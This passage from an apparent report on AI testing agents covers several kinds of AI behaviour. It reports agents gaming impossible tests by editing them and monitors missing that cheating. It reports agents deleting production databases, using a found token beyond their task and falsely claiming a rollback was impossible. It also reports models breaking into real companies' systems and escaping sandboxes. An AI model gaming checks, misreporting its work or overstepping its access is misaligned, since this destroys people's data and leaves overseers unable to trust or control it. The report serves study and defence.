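The researchers detected no loss of performance from the stricter instructions on the unaltered LiveCodeBench problems. The loosest version told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. The strictest told it to stop and explain any flawed test. A team can easily improve its own instructions in the same way, but the SWE-bench results suggest that this will not be enough for work on whole projects.

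Giving the OpenAI models a way to stop helped much more than the strict instructions did, perhaps because the agents could use it. The strict instructions already told them to stop, but after a failed submission the harness sent back the failures and continued the run. With the new option, an agent could flag the task for a person, which ended the run at once. The option did fairly little harm on ordinary tasks. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, so a team would need to test it with its own model.

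Making the tests read-only worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing tests, and preserved its performance on ordinary tasks. An agent can still fit its code to read-only tests. They are also awkward for a testing agent whose job includes updating tests, though a team could lock the existing ones and let the agent propose changes separately.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. A team can reduce that loss by showing the agent some tests and keeping others out of its reach for the final check. But if the team keeps sending the agent the results of the hidden tests, the agent can fit its code to those as well. Someone also has to write the hidden tests, and SpecBench has an average of 93 per task, compared with 59 visible ones.

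Across all the models in ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. The extra attempts may still be worthwhile if something else limits cheating.

A second model is less reliable at catching cheating on complex tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Opus 4 accepted the compatibility argument about outdated setting names. Newer models would probably be better monitors, but they may also write more convincing explanations for their own cheating.

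Asking an agent to review its own work is even less dependable. In the experiment on graphics-chip code and optimization problems, Zhao and colleagues had agents check their attempts for signs of exploitation whenever the visible score improved. This reduced the rate of visible gains without hidden ones from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-chip tasks, but the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the optimization problems.

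Letting a testing agent report conflicts looks like the most worthwhile of these remedies, although the evidence comes from older models. The agent whose test required the wrong area for a circle had instructions to leave the product code alone and continue until every test passed. Playwright's healer is not allowed to ask the user anything. Both rules save people's time, but they also prevent the most useful response when a test contradicts the specification, which is to leave the test failing and ask which of the two is right.

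## Can an agent tell whether an application works by using it?

On current evidence, an agent can only partly tell whether an application works by using it. Agents can find their way around most applications, but in recent experiments even the best missed about four in ten of the faults researchers had set them to find. They do much better when somebody has written down what each screen should show.

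### How testing through the screen works

Most of the tests described so far were code with fixed assertions, but an agent can also test an application by using it as a customer would. A person gives the agent an instruction, such as "buy two $40 tickets and check the receipt". The agent then runs its usual loop, using tools that click, type and capture the page as a screenshot or as a list of the text, buttons and boxes on it. When the model judges that it has finished, it gives a verdict on whether the application works.

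No assertion decides the verdict unless someone adds one. The oracle is the model's own idea of what the page should look like.

Suppose the ticket site has a fault that makes it charge for only one ticket, however many the customer buys. The agent buys two $40 tickets, and the receipt page shows a thank-you message, an order number and a total of $40 instead of $80. An agent that treats reaching the receipt page as its goal will report a pass.

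| What goes wrong | How it could happen in the ticket purchase |
|---|---|
| The agent works round the defect | It notices the $40 in the basket, buys the tickets in two separate orders and gets two correct receipts |
| It blames itself | It assumes that it misclicked when choosing two tickets, and records a slip of its own |
| It misreads the screen | It reads the $40 as $80 |
| Its tools report a click that did nothing | The click on "view receipt" misses, the tool reports success, and the agent states that it checked the receipt |
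| It stops too early | It stops at "payment accepted" and never opens the receipt |

None of these mistakes requires an agent to cheat, as some did on impossible computer-use tasks.

### Working round a defect, or taking the blame for it

Developers mostly train screen-operating agents to complete tasks, and an agent that is good at this gets past obstacles that a tester should report instead.

*SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, had to test whether another agent, Open Interpreter, could back up a folder. Open Interpreter looked in the wrong place and returned a "not found" error. AutoGPT then made the copy itself and did not report the bug. The SpecOps system avoids this by having one agent send the request and a different one check the result. It found 164 real bugs in five products, with an F1 of 0.89.

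*GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents notice defects in phone apps. Its 143 tasks lead an agent through 26 real defects from 12 Android apps without mentioning the defects. In one app, a "Clear Completed" button doesn't remove the completed items. Agents either found another way to finish the task or concluded that they had clicked in the wrong place.

GUITester divides the work among four agents. A planner adds small probes to the task, such as submitting an empty form, and an executor clicks and types. After each action, a monitor checks only whether something went wrong. If so, it halts that part of the task before the executor can work around the problem. A reflector then reviews the history, with each click marked on the screenshot, and decides whether the agent or the app was at fault.

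| Set-up | Recall, one run | F1, one run | Recall, three runs | F1, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best plain agent | 16.73% | 22.95% | 26.95% | 33.35% |
| The same model inside GUITester | 28.10% | 32.18% | 47.90% | 48.90% |

Recall here is the share of tasks in which the agent found the defect. In the three-run columns, a defect counts as found if the agent found it in at least one of the three runs.

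The division of labour probably helped, but it may not explain the whole gain, because GUITester also used two other models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-Plus. False alarms remained common. Judging by the single-run figures, when either set-up reported a defect in a task, it reported the right one only about 37% of the time. GUITester sometimes reported a page as broken because it took six or seven seconds to load.

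### Do the newest models notice more?

Agents can detect some defects by using an application. *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended earlier work to 508 defects in 61 Android apps, including visual defects such as overlapping text. It scored separately whether an agent reached the right screen, triggered the defect and detected it. Detection was still the weakest step. The best model in a comparison that included GPT-6 Astra had a recall of 57.02%.

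*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on a harder job, finding and repairing a real bug in each of 200 web applications. The agents had the code, a running copy and a browser, but the request named only an area of the product. The best agent, Cursor with Grok 4.6, succeeded on 59.0% of the tasks. The researchers also traced how far 14 of the agents got.

| Stage | Average share of runs that got this far |
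|---|---|
| Reached the feature with the bug | 75.4% |
| Identified the faulty behaviour | 50.0% |
| Found the cause | 43.8% |
| Fixed the bug | 41.0% |
| Fixed it without breaking nearby features | 40.8% |

The agents most often fail after reaching the feature, when they have to identify the fault. Five of the agents fixed the bug on 35.0% to 51.5% of the tasks without a description of it, and on 96.0% to 96.5% when they were given one.

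One of the bugs was in Focalboard, a tool for project boards. When one user shares a board with another, the board never appears in the second user's sidebar. Reproducing the bug takes nine steps and two accounts. Yao and colleagues examined four agents on this task, and all four reached the sidebar where the board was missing. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment. Claude Opus 5 concluded that the behaviour was intended, because the project's existing tests required the sidebar to stay unchanged. A poor test can therefore mislead an agent even when the fault is visible on the screen.

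Agents also rarely opened a browser unless told to test in one. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser on 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. GLM 5.3's success rate was 31.5% without the instruction and 43.5% with it.

These scores somewhat understate the agents' ability, because each task counts only one bug and an agent gets no credit for repairing others. But any user would recognize the bugs as faults.

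### Turning the instruction into explicit checks

If agents fail mainly because they don't know what to expect, it should help to write the expectations down before they click. Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WebTestPilot*, built a system that does this from a written requirement. It splits the requirement into steps, each with a condition that should hold beforehand, an action, and an expected result. It then turns the conditions and expected results into checks that a computer can run. For the step that sets the number of tickets to two, the check might be:

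```python
assert basket.total == ticket.price * basket.quantity
```

If the page shows two $40 tickets and a total of $40, the check fails. A model still has to read the three numbers from the page and may misread them, but it no longer decides whether the result looks good enough.

WebTestPilot also keeps a history of the pages it has visited and recognizes when it returns to one. This lets it compare a shopping basket before and after a purchase and check that the subtotal rose by exactly the price of the new item.

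Teoh and colleagues wrote 100 requirements for four open-source web applications and injected one bug for each. They compared WebTestPilot with PinATA, an earlier testing agent that keeps its notes as free text.

| | PinATA | WebTestPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed correctly | 8% | 99% |
| Precision in detecting bugs | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Recall in detecting bugs | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bugs found, of 23 reproduced from real reports | 15 | 22 |

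About three in four of PinATA's alarms were false, probably in part because it often got lost. Two other agents, LaVague and NaviQAte, completed 64% and 54% of the tests. The bug comparison excludes them because both count reaching the end of a test as success, so either would pass the $40 receipt every time.

The requirements in this experiment were unusually good. Teoh and colleagues based them on user documentation and assumed that each one stated every condition, action and expected outcome. When they removed a tenth of the sentences, the share of tests that WebTestPilot completed with GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 70%. Rewriting the requirements in a different style caused the same drop, so the system is sensitive to wording as well as to missing information.

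WebTestPilot can infer some expectations that nobody wrote down, such as that a total should equal price times quantity. It could not infer a shop's discount rule unless the rule appeared in its input. On an unfinished warehouse system at China Mobile, WebTestPilot ran 56 tests in 33 minutes and found eight bugs, five of which involved missing or wrong data.

### When the tools misreport the screen

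An agent knows only what its tools return. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures of this layer in 40 open-source projects that let agents operate websites, desktops or phones. The failures led to incorrect results in 86.6% of cases. In 119 of them, nothing crashed or stopped to signal that something was wrong. Examples include:

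- UI-TARS-desktop typed a WhatsApp message, but its click on the send button landed on the agent's own transparent status window. The message was never sent.
- The tool cua reported that a key press had succeeded before the computer had redrawn the screen, so the next capture showed the old state.
- gemini-browser declared that it had saved a file, but had not written one.
- Skyvern's browser helper marks an action as completed without looking at the page again.

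A tester with such tools can report a false failure or a false pass. If the ticket site works but a tool captures the basket too early, the agent sees $40 for two tickets and reports a fault. If the click on "view receipt" has no effect, the agent may pass a page that it never opened.

Shao and colleagues confirmed 99 defects from bug reports, then searched the other projects for the same mistakes, so the 335 failures do not show how often a run goes wrong. The study is better evidence that the mistakes are widespread, since 90% of the projects had at least two types of mistake. Most of the agents do general tasks rather than testing, and the versions studied date from January 2026.

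A simple fix for many of these defects is to have the agent look at the page again after each action and confirm that it changed as expected. Shao and colleagues built a program that searches an agent's code for missing checks of this kind. On 20 further projects, it found 76.8% of the known defects, and 57.3% of its reports were correct.

### Right result, different route

An agent can also complete a task correctly and still fail a test that prescribes a route. For example, a script might require the seat map, the basket, the payment page and the receipt, in that order. An agent that clicks "buy now" skips the basket and fails, even if the receipt is correct. A slow connection can also cause a failure, by adding a loading screen that isn't in the script. Such a test is flaky because agents vary their routes from run to run.

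*trajectory-judge* (2026) measured this for agents that call software tools. A rule that required certain steps in sequence caught all 50 faults in which an agent used the wrong tool. It also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the benchmark's own checker had passed.

GitHub's *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic* proposes a "Trust Layer" for Copilot cloud agent that relies neither on brittle scripts nor on a model's unexplained opinion. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, set out the method:

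1. Record two to ten runs that are known to be correct, as sequences of screenshots.
2. Merge the screenshots that show the same state. Image comparison settles the clear cases, and a model settles the doubtful ones.
3. Find the states that every successful route has to pass through.
4. Pass a new run if it contains those states in the right order and ends in the right one. Extra states in between do no harm.

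For the ticket site, the seat map, payment page and receipt would be essential, and the basket and loading screen optional.

Sharma and colleagues tried the method on an agent operating VS Code, a program for editing code. After learning from three correct runs, it gave the right verdict on all 25 others. They report 82.2% accuracy and 60% recall for the agent's own verdicts, but those figures must rest on some other count, because no whole number of correct verdicts out of 25 gives 82.2%. Every product fault was the same, a missing extension, so the test demonstrates the method more than it measures its accuracy. The method was weaker at explaining failures, correctly labelling 8 of 11 product bugs but only 1 of 3 errors by the agent.

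This approach reduces false alarms, but it might miss the $40 receipt. Image comparison could treat two receipts that differ by one digit as the same state. If the site already had the fault when somebody recorded the "correct" runs, later runs must end with the faulty receipt to pass, much as a fault-enforcing test records a wrong price.

### Why ten passes can all be wrong

Repeating a run helps with random errors. Teoh and colleagues showed five models a screenshot of a shopping basket and asked each of them ten times whether it contained only one item. They got seven distinct answers. If an agent misreads the ticket total at random in one run out of five, the majority verdict of three runs is wrong about one time in ten.

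But if the agent never compares the total with the ticket price, every run will pass. Ten identical verdicts show that the agent is consistent, not that its criteria for a correct receipt are right. The ten runs also leave ten orders in the application.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that many misses are of this repeatable type. The best plain agent found the defect in 16.73% of tasks on a single run. If its misses had been random, it would have found the defect in about 42% of tasks over three runs. It did so in only 26.95%, so it tended to miss the same defects each time.

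Giving agents more time also seems to help only up to a point. Yao and colleagues gave three agents between 20 and 80 minutes on the same 40 tasks. Success rates rose with more time up to 40 minutes, but not beyond that, although the sample is too small to be sure.

### What a second model adds

A second model can review the run and give its own verdict. It isn't trying to complete the tester's task, such as making a purchase, so it should be less likely to explain away an obstacle. It may also correctly read a number that the tester misread. GUITester's monitor and reflector work this way. How much the review helps depends on what the second model can see and what it has been told to look for.

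A judge that reads only the tester's final message can't detect a fault that left the message unchanged, as *trajectory-judge* points out. Screenshots are better evidence, but they omit whatever was off the screen. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model that judged 120 runs from screenshots agreed with human verdicts on 95 of them. A program that read the application's internal state agreed on 113.

Even a judge with the right information may not use it well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) asked five models to act as judges and distinguish real successes from false ones on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65. Giving Claude Sonnet the full task specification changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632.

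SWEeper-Bench, by contrast, has a judge that is hardly ever wrong. The judge is an agent that operates the repaired application by following written steps, with explicit criteria for a pass and a fail. On the tests for the bugs, it passed about 0.2% of the faulty versions and 99.8% of the corrected ones. The default judge runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, which succeeded on only 42.0% of the tasks when it had to find and fix the bugs itself. The criteria probably account for most of the difference. But people wrote them knowing what the bug was, which a team looking for unknown faults can't do.

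A long recording also makes judging harder. In GUITestScape, three general-purpose models judged whether a tester had correctly detected a defect, and they recognized 54% to 67% of the correct detections. A purpose-built judge, which had correctness criteria for each app and looked only at the relevant part of the run, recognized 97.12%. Without the step that selected the relevant part, it recognized 76.92%.

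All these comparisons treat human verdicts as correct, but people make the same mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful runs from AgentRewardBench, a human-labelled collection, and rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the task asked for the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent picked one with a mobile screenshot.

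For the ticket purchase, the best second check may be a few lines of code, rather than a model, that read the order from the site's database and compare its total with $80. The receipt page still needs its own check, because a site can store $80 and display $40.

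## How do agents come to change or destroy the systems they work on?

An agent that checks a ticket purchase against the site's database needs a login to that database, and a login that can read orders can often delete them too. Most of the damage on record happened when an agent with this kind of access made an ordinary mistake, such as running a command against the wrong database, using a password it had found, or deleting things it hadn't created while cleaning up. In fewer but more worrying cases, models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises that their instructions described as simulations.

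When the damage happened, most of these agents were building or repairing software, and few were testing it. But testing agents use the same tools and often have the same access, and test runs routinely create and delete data.

### A command for a disposable copy reaches the live database

Prisma is a tool for managing a database's schema, the layout of its tables. Each change to the schema is a migration, a file of database commands. To plan the next migration, older versions of Prisma replay all the earlier ones in a scratch database, called the shadow database, to work out what the real schema should be.

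In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, Madden (2026) writes that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. This is normally harmless because Prisma creates the shadow database itself. Many hosting services don't allow that, so the programmer has to supply the address of a spare database. If the address belongs to the live database, Prisma empties the live database.

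The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates one such case to 28 July 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report, retells it from the developer's post on Reddit:

1. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and connected Claude Opus 5 directly to its live database at Supabase, a hosting service.
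2. The developer let the agent read the code, run commands and repair the schema and content on its own.
3. The agent wrote some temporary scripts and ran Prisma commands.
4. It then ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two layouts, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database.
5. Prisma emptied the database and began to rebuild it from an out-of-date folder of migrations.
6. A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then that it had destroyed the database and was to blame.

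The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared altogether because the old migrations had never created them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups.

The fourth step is an easy mistake to make because a command called "diff" normally changes nothing, and Prisma showed no warning. Two users of another hosting service, Railway, have described the same accident with the same command, and neither mentions an agent. azarapersi lost every table in a healthy database (*Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*), and bushmasterhtps's application stopped working (*Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*). Prisma 8, the version that Madden's article promotes, has no shadow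 database.

The Supabase case rests on one developer's account. The AI Incident Database lists two further reports, but they seem to be retellings, and one of them dates the accident to early August, after Antipov wrote about it. Antipov's account does not show whether the model had recognised the address as the live one.

### A found password opens more than the task needs

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the company was using the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment. The next day, its founder, Crane, described what went wrong in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

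The agent ran into login details that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It needed a token, a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

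Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them.

#### What PocketOS got back

Crane wrote that post before Railway had recovered any data, and some later accounts treat the losses it reported as final. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the security company Cyera, states that some recent data was permanently lost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a nine-second deletion, evidently the same one, and reports that the backups could not be recovered.

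The data was recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib 2026, ABC News) reports that both sides confirmed this. Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday and said it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, for Railway) explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. The account that the data was recovered is much stronger because Crane had been furious with Railway and had no reason to help it exaggerate.

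#### What the token allowed

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could restrict a token's access. Crane says every Railway token gave full control and that customers could not limit it by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some tied to a single project or environment, but that PocketOS had an account-wide token. He concedes that this kind was the easiest to create.

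Railway and Crane are partly discussing different kinds of limits. Railway's customers could limit where a token worked, but Crane wanted to limit what it could do. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion. A delay would also have helped. Deletions made through Railway's website waited 48 hours and could be undone, while those requested by programs took effect at once. Railway has since applied the same delay to both.

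When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. This is weaker evidence than the "confession" Crane calls it, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question. Still, nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent did check.

#### The Replit deletion of July 2025

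Written rules had already failed to stop an agent in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of such events, notes that he had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. *SNARE* (2026) cites a count under which the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies were lost.

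*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) adds that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback was impossible. That was false, since Replit's rollback restored the data. Lemkin reportedly complained of false test results as well. If he was right, the same agent both reported false passes and destroyed the system it was working on, but the evidence for the false results is weaker because it is a single user's complaint.

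Lemkin's freeze and the rules Cursor and PocketOS had set against destructive commands were instructions to the models. They did not change what each agent's login allowed it to do.

### Clean-up removes real files and records

Tests often create temporary files or records and delete them at the end. If the clean-up command has the wrong address, it deletes something else.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted some users' home directories, the folders that hold their personal files. Programs find this folder through a setting called HOME. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI called the deletions an "honest mistake" and said the model had tried to use HOME for a temporary directory but accidentally deleted the real home directory. This happened in "a handful" of cases, all in a mode that gave the model full access to the computer, without a sandbox to limit which files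 it could reach.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had already reported that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In the card's evaluation of accidental data loss, the strongest GPT-5.6 model scored only slightly below its predecessor. That evaluation tested whether a model preserves a user's changes to the files it is working on, so a model could score well and still delete the wrong folder.

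An agent can also delete a live system by cleaning up from an outdated list. In February 2026, an agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community, with Terraform, a tool that records the cloud services it manages. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which removes the services in that record. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* reports that the record was outdated and that the command deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a snapshot that only Amazon could access.

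*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes an anonymous team whose developers had let agents run commands without approving each one, on computers that held logins to production. While debugging, two agents deleted tables from production systems. Both were scratch tables that a developer had just made and meant to rebuild, so nobody lost anything, and the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents.

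### The agent changes the system so that an error goes away

An agent can get the shop's outdated $80 test to pass by undoing the new discount. In a pull request, a reviewer can at least see that edit and reject it. An agent connected to a running system can make the same kind of change with no review.

Madden describes a case in which an agent was asked to add one field to a database schema and ended up deleting 87 tables. The project's settings file pointed at the production database. Database tools often warn about data loss in an error message that also names the option for overriding the warning. Madden argues that an agent uses that option because its goal is "a green exit code", the signal that a command finished without an error. This explanation is one engineer's reading of a user's bug report, but it is consistent with the experiments in which agents violated a specification to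 pass an impossible test.

Halamish and Tokarev cite a press report of a similar incident at Amazon. An agent troubleshooting a production environment chose to "delete and recreate" part of it, which took down a cost-analysis service for about 13 hours. In a test environment this would be a good repair, because the deleted part would have no users.

### Instructions describe a real system as a simulation

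In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organizations' systems without permission. Anthropic was testing the models themselves, rather than using them to test a product, with exercises in which a model attacks a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. It had left off its usual security safeguards to measure what the models could do.

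The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them with access. None of the prompts listed which systems were part of the exercise.

| Model | What it did to real systems | Signs that they were real | How it interpreted the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded a company's user data and changed records | A working website with 433 users | The company was real but had to be part of the exercise |
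| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Real web domains, and a check against automated sign-ups | An elaborate simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into a third party's system | Genuine security certificates, and later a real company's name | A sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised the company and stopped |
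| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's information | Machines that it noted might be unrelated to the exercise | Part of the exercise |

#### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered all but the Opus 4.6 case. It described these incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as it should. The models had false information and believed it, which was arguably reasonable.

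By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blames two faults in the models as well as the misconfiguration. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whichever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish the task even when that could cause harm.

The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that it saw as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its actions. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable, but it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation.

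Anthropic also replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, this time with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. This counts heavily against the July explanation, because a model that acted only on a mistaken belief should have acted less often as the belief weakened. When told outright that the system was on the public internet, the model did not publish the package there, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

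Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It knew that the company was real and never asked whether it had permission.

| What Anthropic added to the replay | Share in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

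Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these experiments. Each replay begins partway through a run, so a model may simply continue the earlier behaviour. Other models graded most of the results. Anthropic is also judging its own products, though it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation.

#### Tasks with no way out

Three of the four incidents began after the model had failed to finish the exercise by legitimate means. Opus 4.7 had spent most of its run attacking the intended target without success. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command did not work.

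Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to end the task, and told the model it would not be penalised for using it. In every one of these replays, the model quit within four turns of losing its target. In the original run it stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, but that was probably luck, because in replays from the same point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

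#### Newer models and other companies

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was correct, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

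This result is a problem for software testing, where agents are supposed to work on copies and invented data. A model that treats "this is only a simulation" as permission is safe only when it really is in a simulation. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in one when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

The problem has occurred in more than one test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet after the institute had deliberately given it access. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their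 models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### Was the model at fault, or its access?

A single restriction on access would probably have prevented each accident, however badly the model behaved. The last column below is a judgement based on the published accounts.

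| Case | Was the agent testing? | Sign that the system was real | Single barrier that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase, July 2026 | No, repairing a schema | The developer had connected it to the live database | A separate database for development |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unclear; it was working in staging | None that it is known to have checked | A token that could only change domains |
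| Replit, July 2025 | No, building an application | The user had declared a code freeze | A read-only login during the freeze |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | No, moving infrastructure | Not reported | A login that could not delete databases |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Not reported | The folder held the user's own files | A sandbox |
| The 87 tables | No, adding a field | The settings file held the production address | A settings file for a test database |
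| Amazon's outage | No, troubleshooting | Not reported | A person's approval before any deletion |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No, Anthropic was testing the models | Listed for each model above | A closed internet connection |

Several writers therefore blame the access that agents are given. Madden calls database losses of this kind tool failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar similarly treats the test incidents as failures of containment. Both work for companies that sell such protection, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If a token lacks permission to delete a volume, neither a careless model nor a tired programmer can use it to do so. The cases of the two Railway users who emptied their own databases also support the argument.

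Models with the same access behave very differently, so access can't be the only cause. Anthropic gave its models simulated coding and data tasks, unrelated to security, that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Anthropic attributes part of the difference to its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version on some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, but it released a version trained without them, largely because employees found that one more usable. The company now believes this choice was a mistake and probably made the model worse behaved.

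The PocketOS case is hard to place on either side. The agent wasn't given that token for its task but went looking for one, and a team that reviews only the logins it has handed out would have missed the token. An employee who found a colleague's password and used it to delete a disk would be at fault, even though the password should not have been left where others could find it. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of the model's responsibility.

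*The Agent Incident Registry* describes such events as "system failures", caused by a model's behaviour together with its logins, tools and delegated authority. That seems right about the causes, but a team deciding what to fix first should still start with access, because it can check permissions before the agent runs. Tests don't show how a model will react to a situation nobody thought to simulate, and Anthropic's own pre-release checks missed this one.

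### Why collections of incidents give no rate

Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and narrowed them to 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organization without an outside attacker. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. The cases show that such damage happens and what forms it takes, but not how often it happens, because nobody counted the times an agent had the same access and did no harm.

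The growth in cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. The researchers found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December. They point out that the use of coding agents was spreading quickly at the time. If ten times as many people use agents, the number of accidents can rise even if each session becomes safer.

Reports also reach the public unevenly. A deleted production database attracts attention, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. The harmless deletions in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* appear in a collection only because someone wrote them up as an example. Halamish and Tokarev believe companies keep many cases private, especially leaked secrets and badly set permissions. Their collection has 65 deletions but only 23 cases of silent damage, a group that includes fake test passes. Since a false pass looks exactly like a true one,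 the count of silent damage is probably much further from the true total than the count of deletions.

The entries need checking. The categories in Halamish and Tokarev's study add up to 218 cases instead of 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one, and they misreport how the PocketOS case ended. Some of the cases concern robotaxis and trading programs. Other trackers rely on AI-generated summaries. The one in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) draws on press coverage and describes users affected "globally", while OpenAI reported a handful of cases.

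Anthropic's search comes closer to measuring a rate because it started from the runs rather than from complaints. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Dividing four by either number would be a poor estimate of the risk from an agent that tests a web shop, because the incidents all came from attack exercises with the safeguards off and most of the other transcripts came from different kinds of work.

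## How can a test environment limit what an agent changes?

A test environment limits what an agent changes mainly by leaving out what it could damage or misuse. An agent can't delete customer records that the environment doesn't hold, or use a production password that isn't there. Barriers that rely on someone reading and refusing a request are much weaker, and backups help only after the damage has happened.

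### Seven barriers and what they miss

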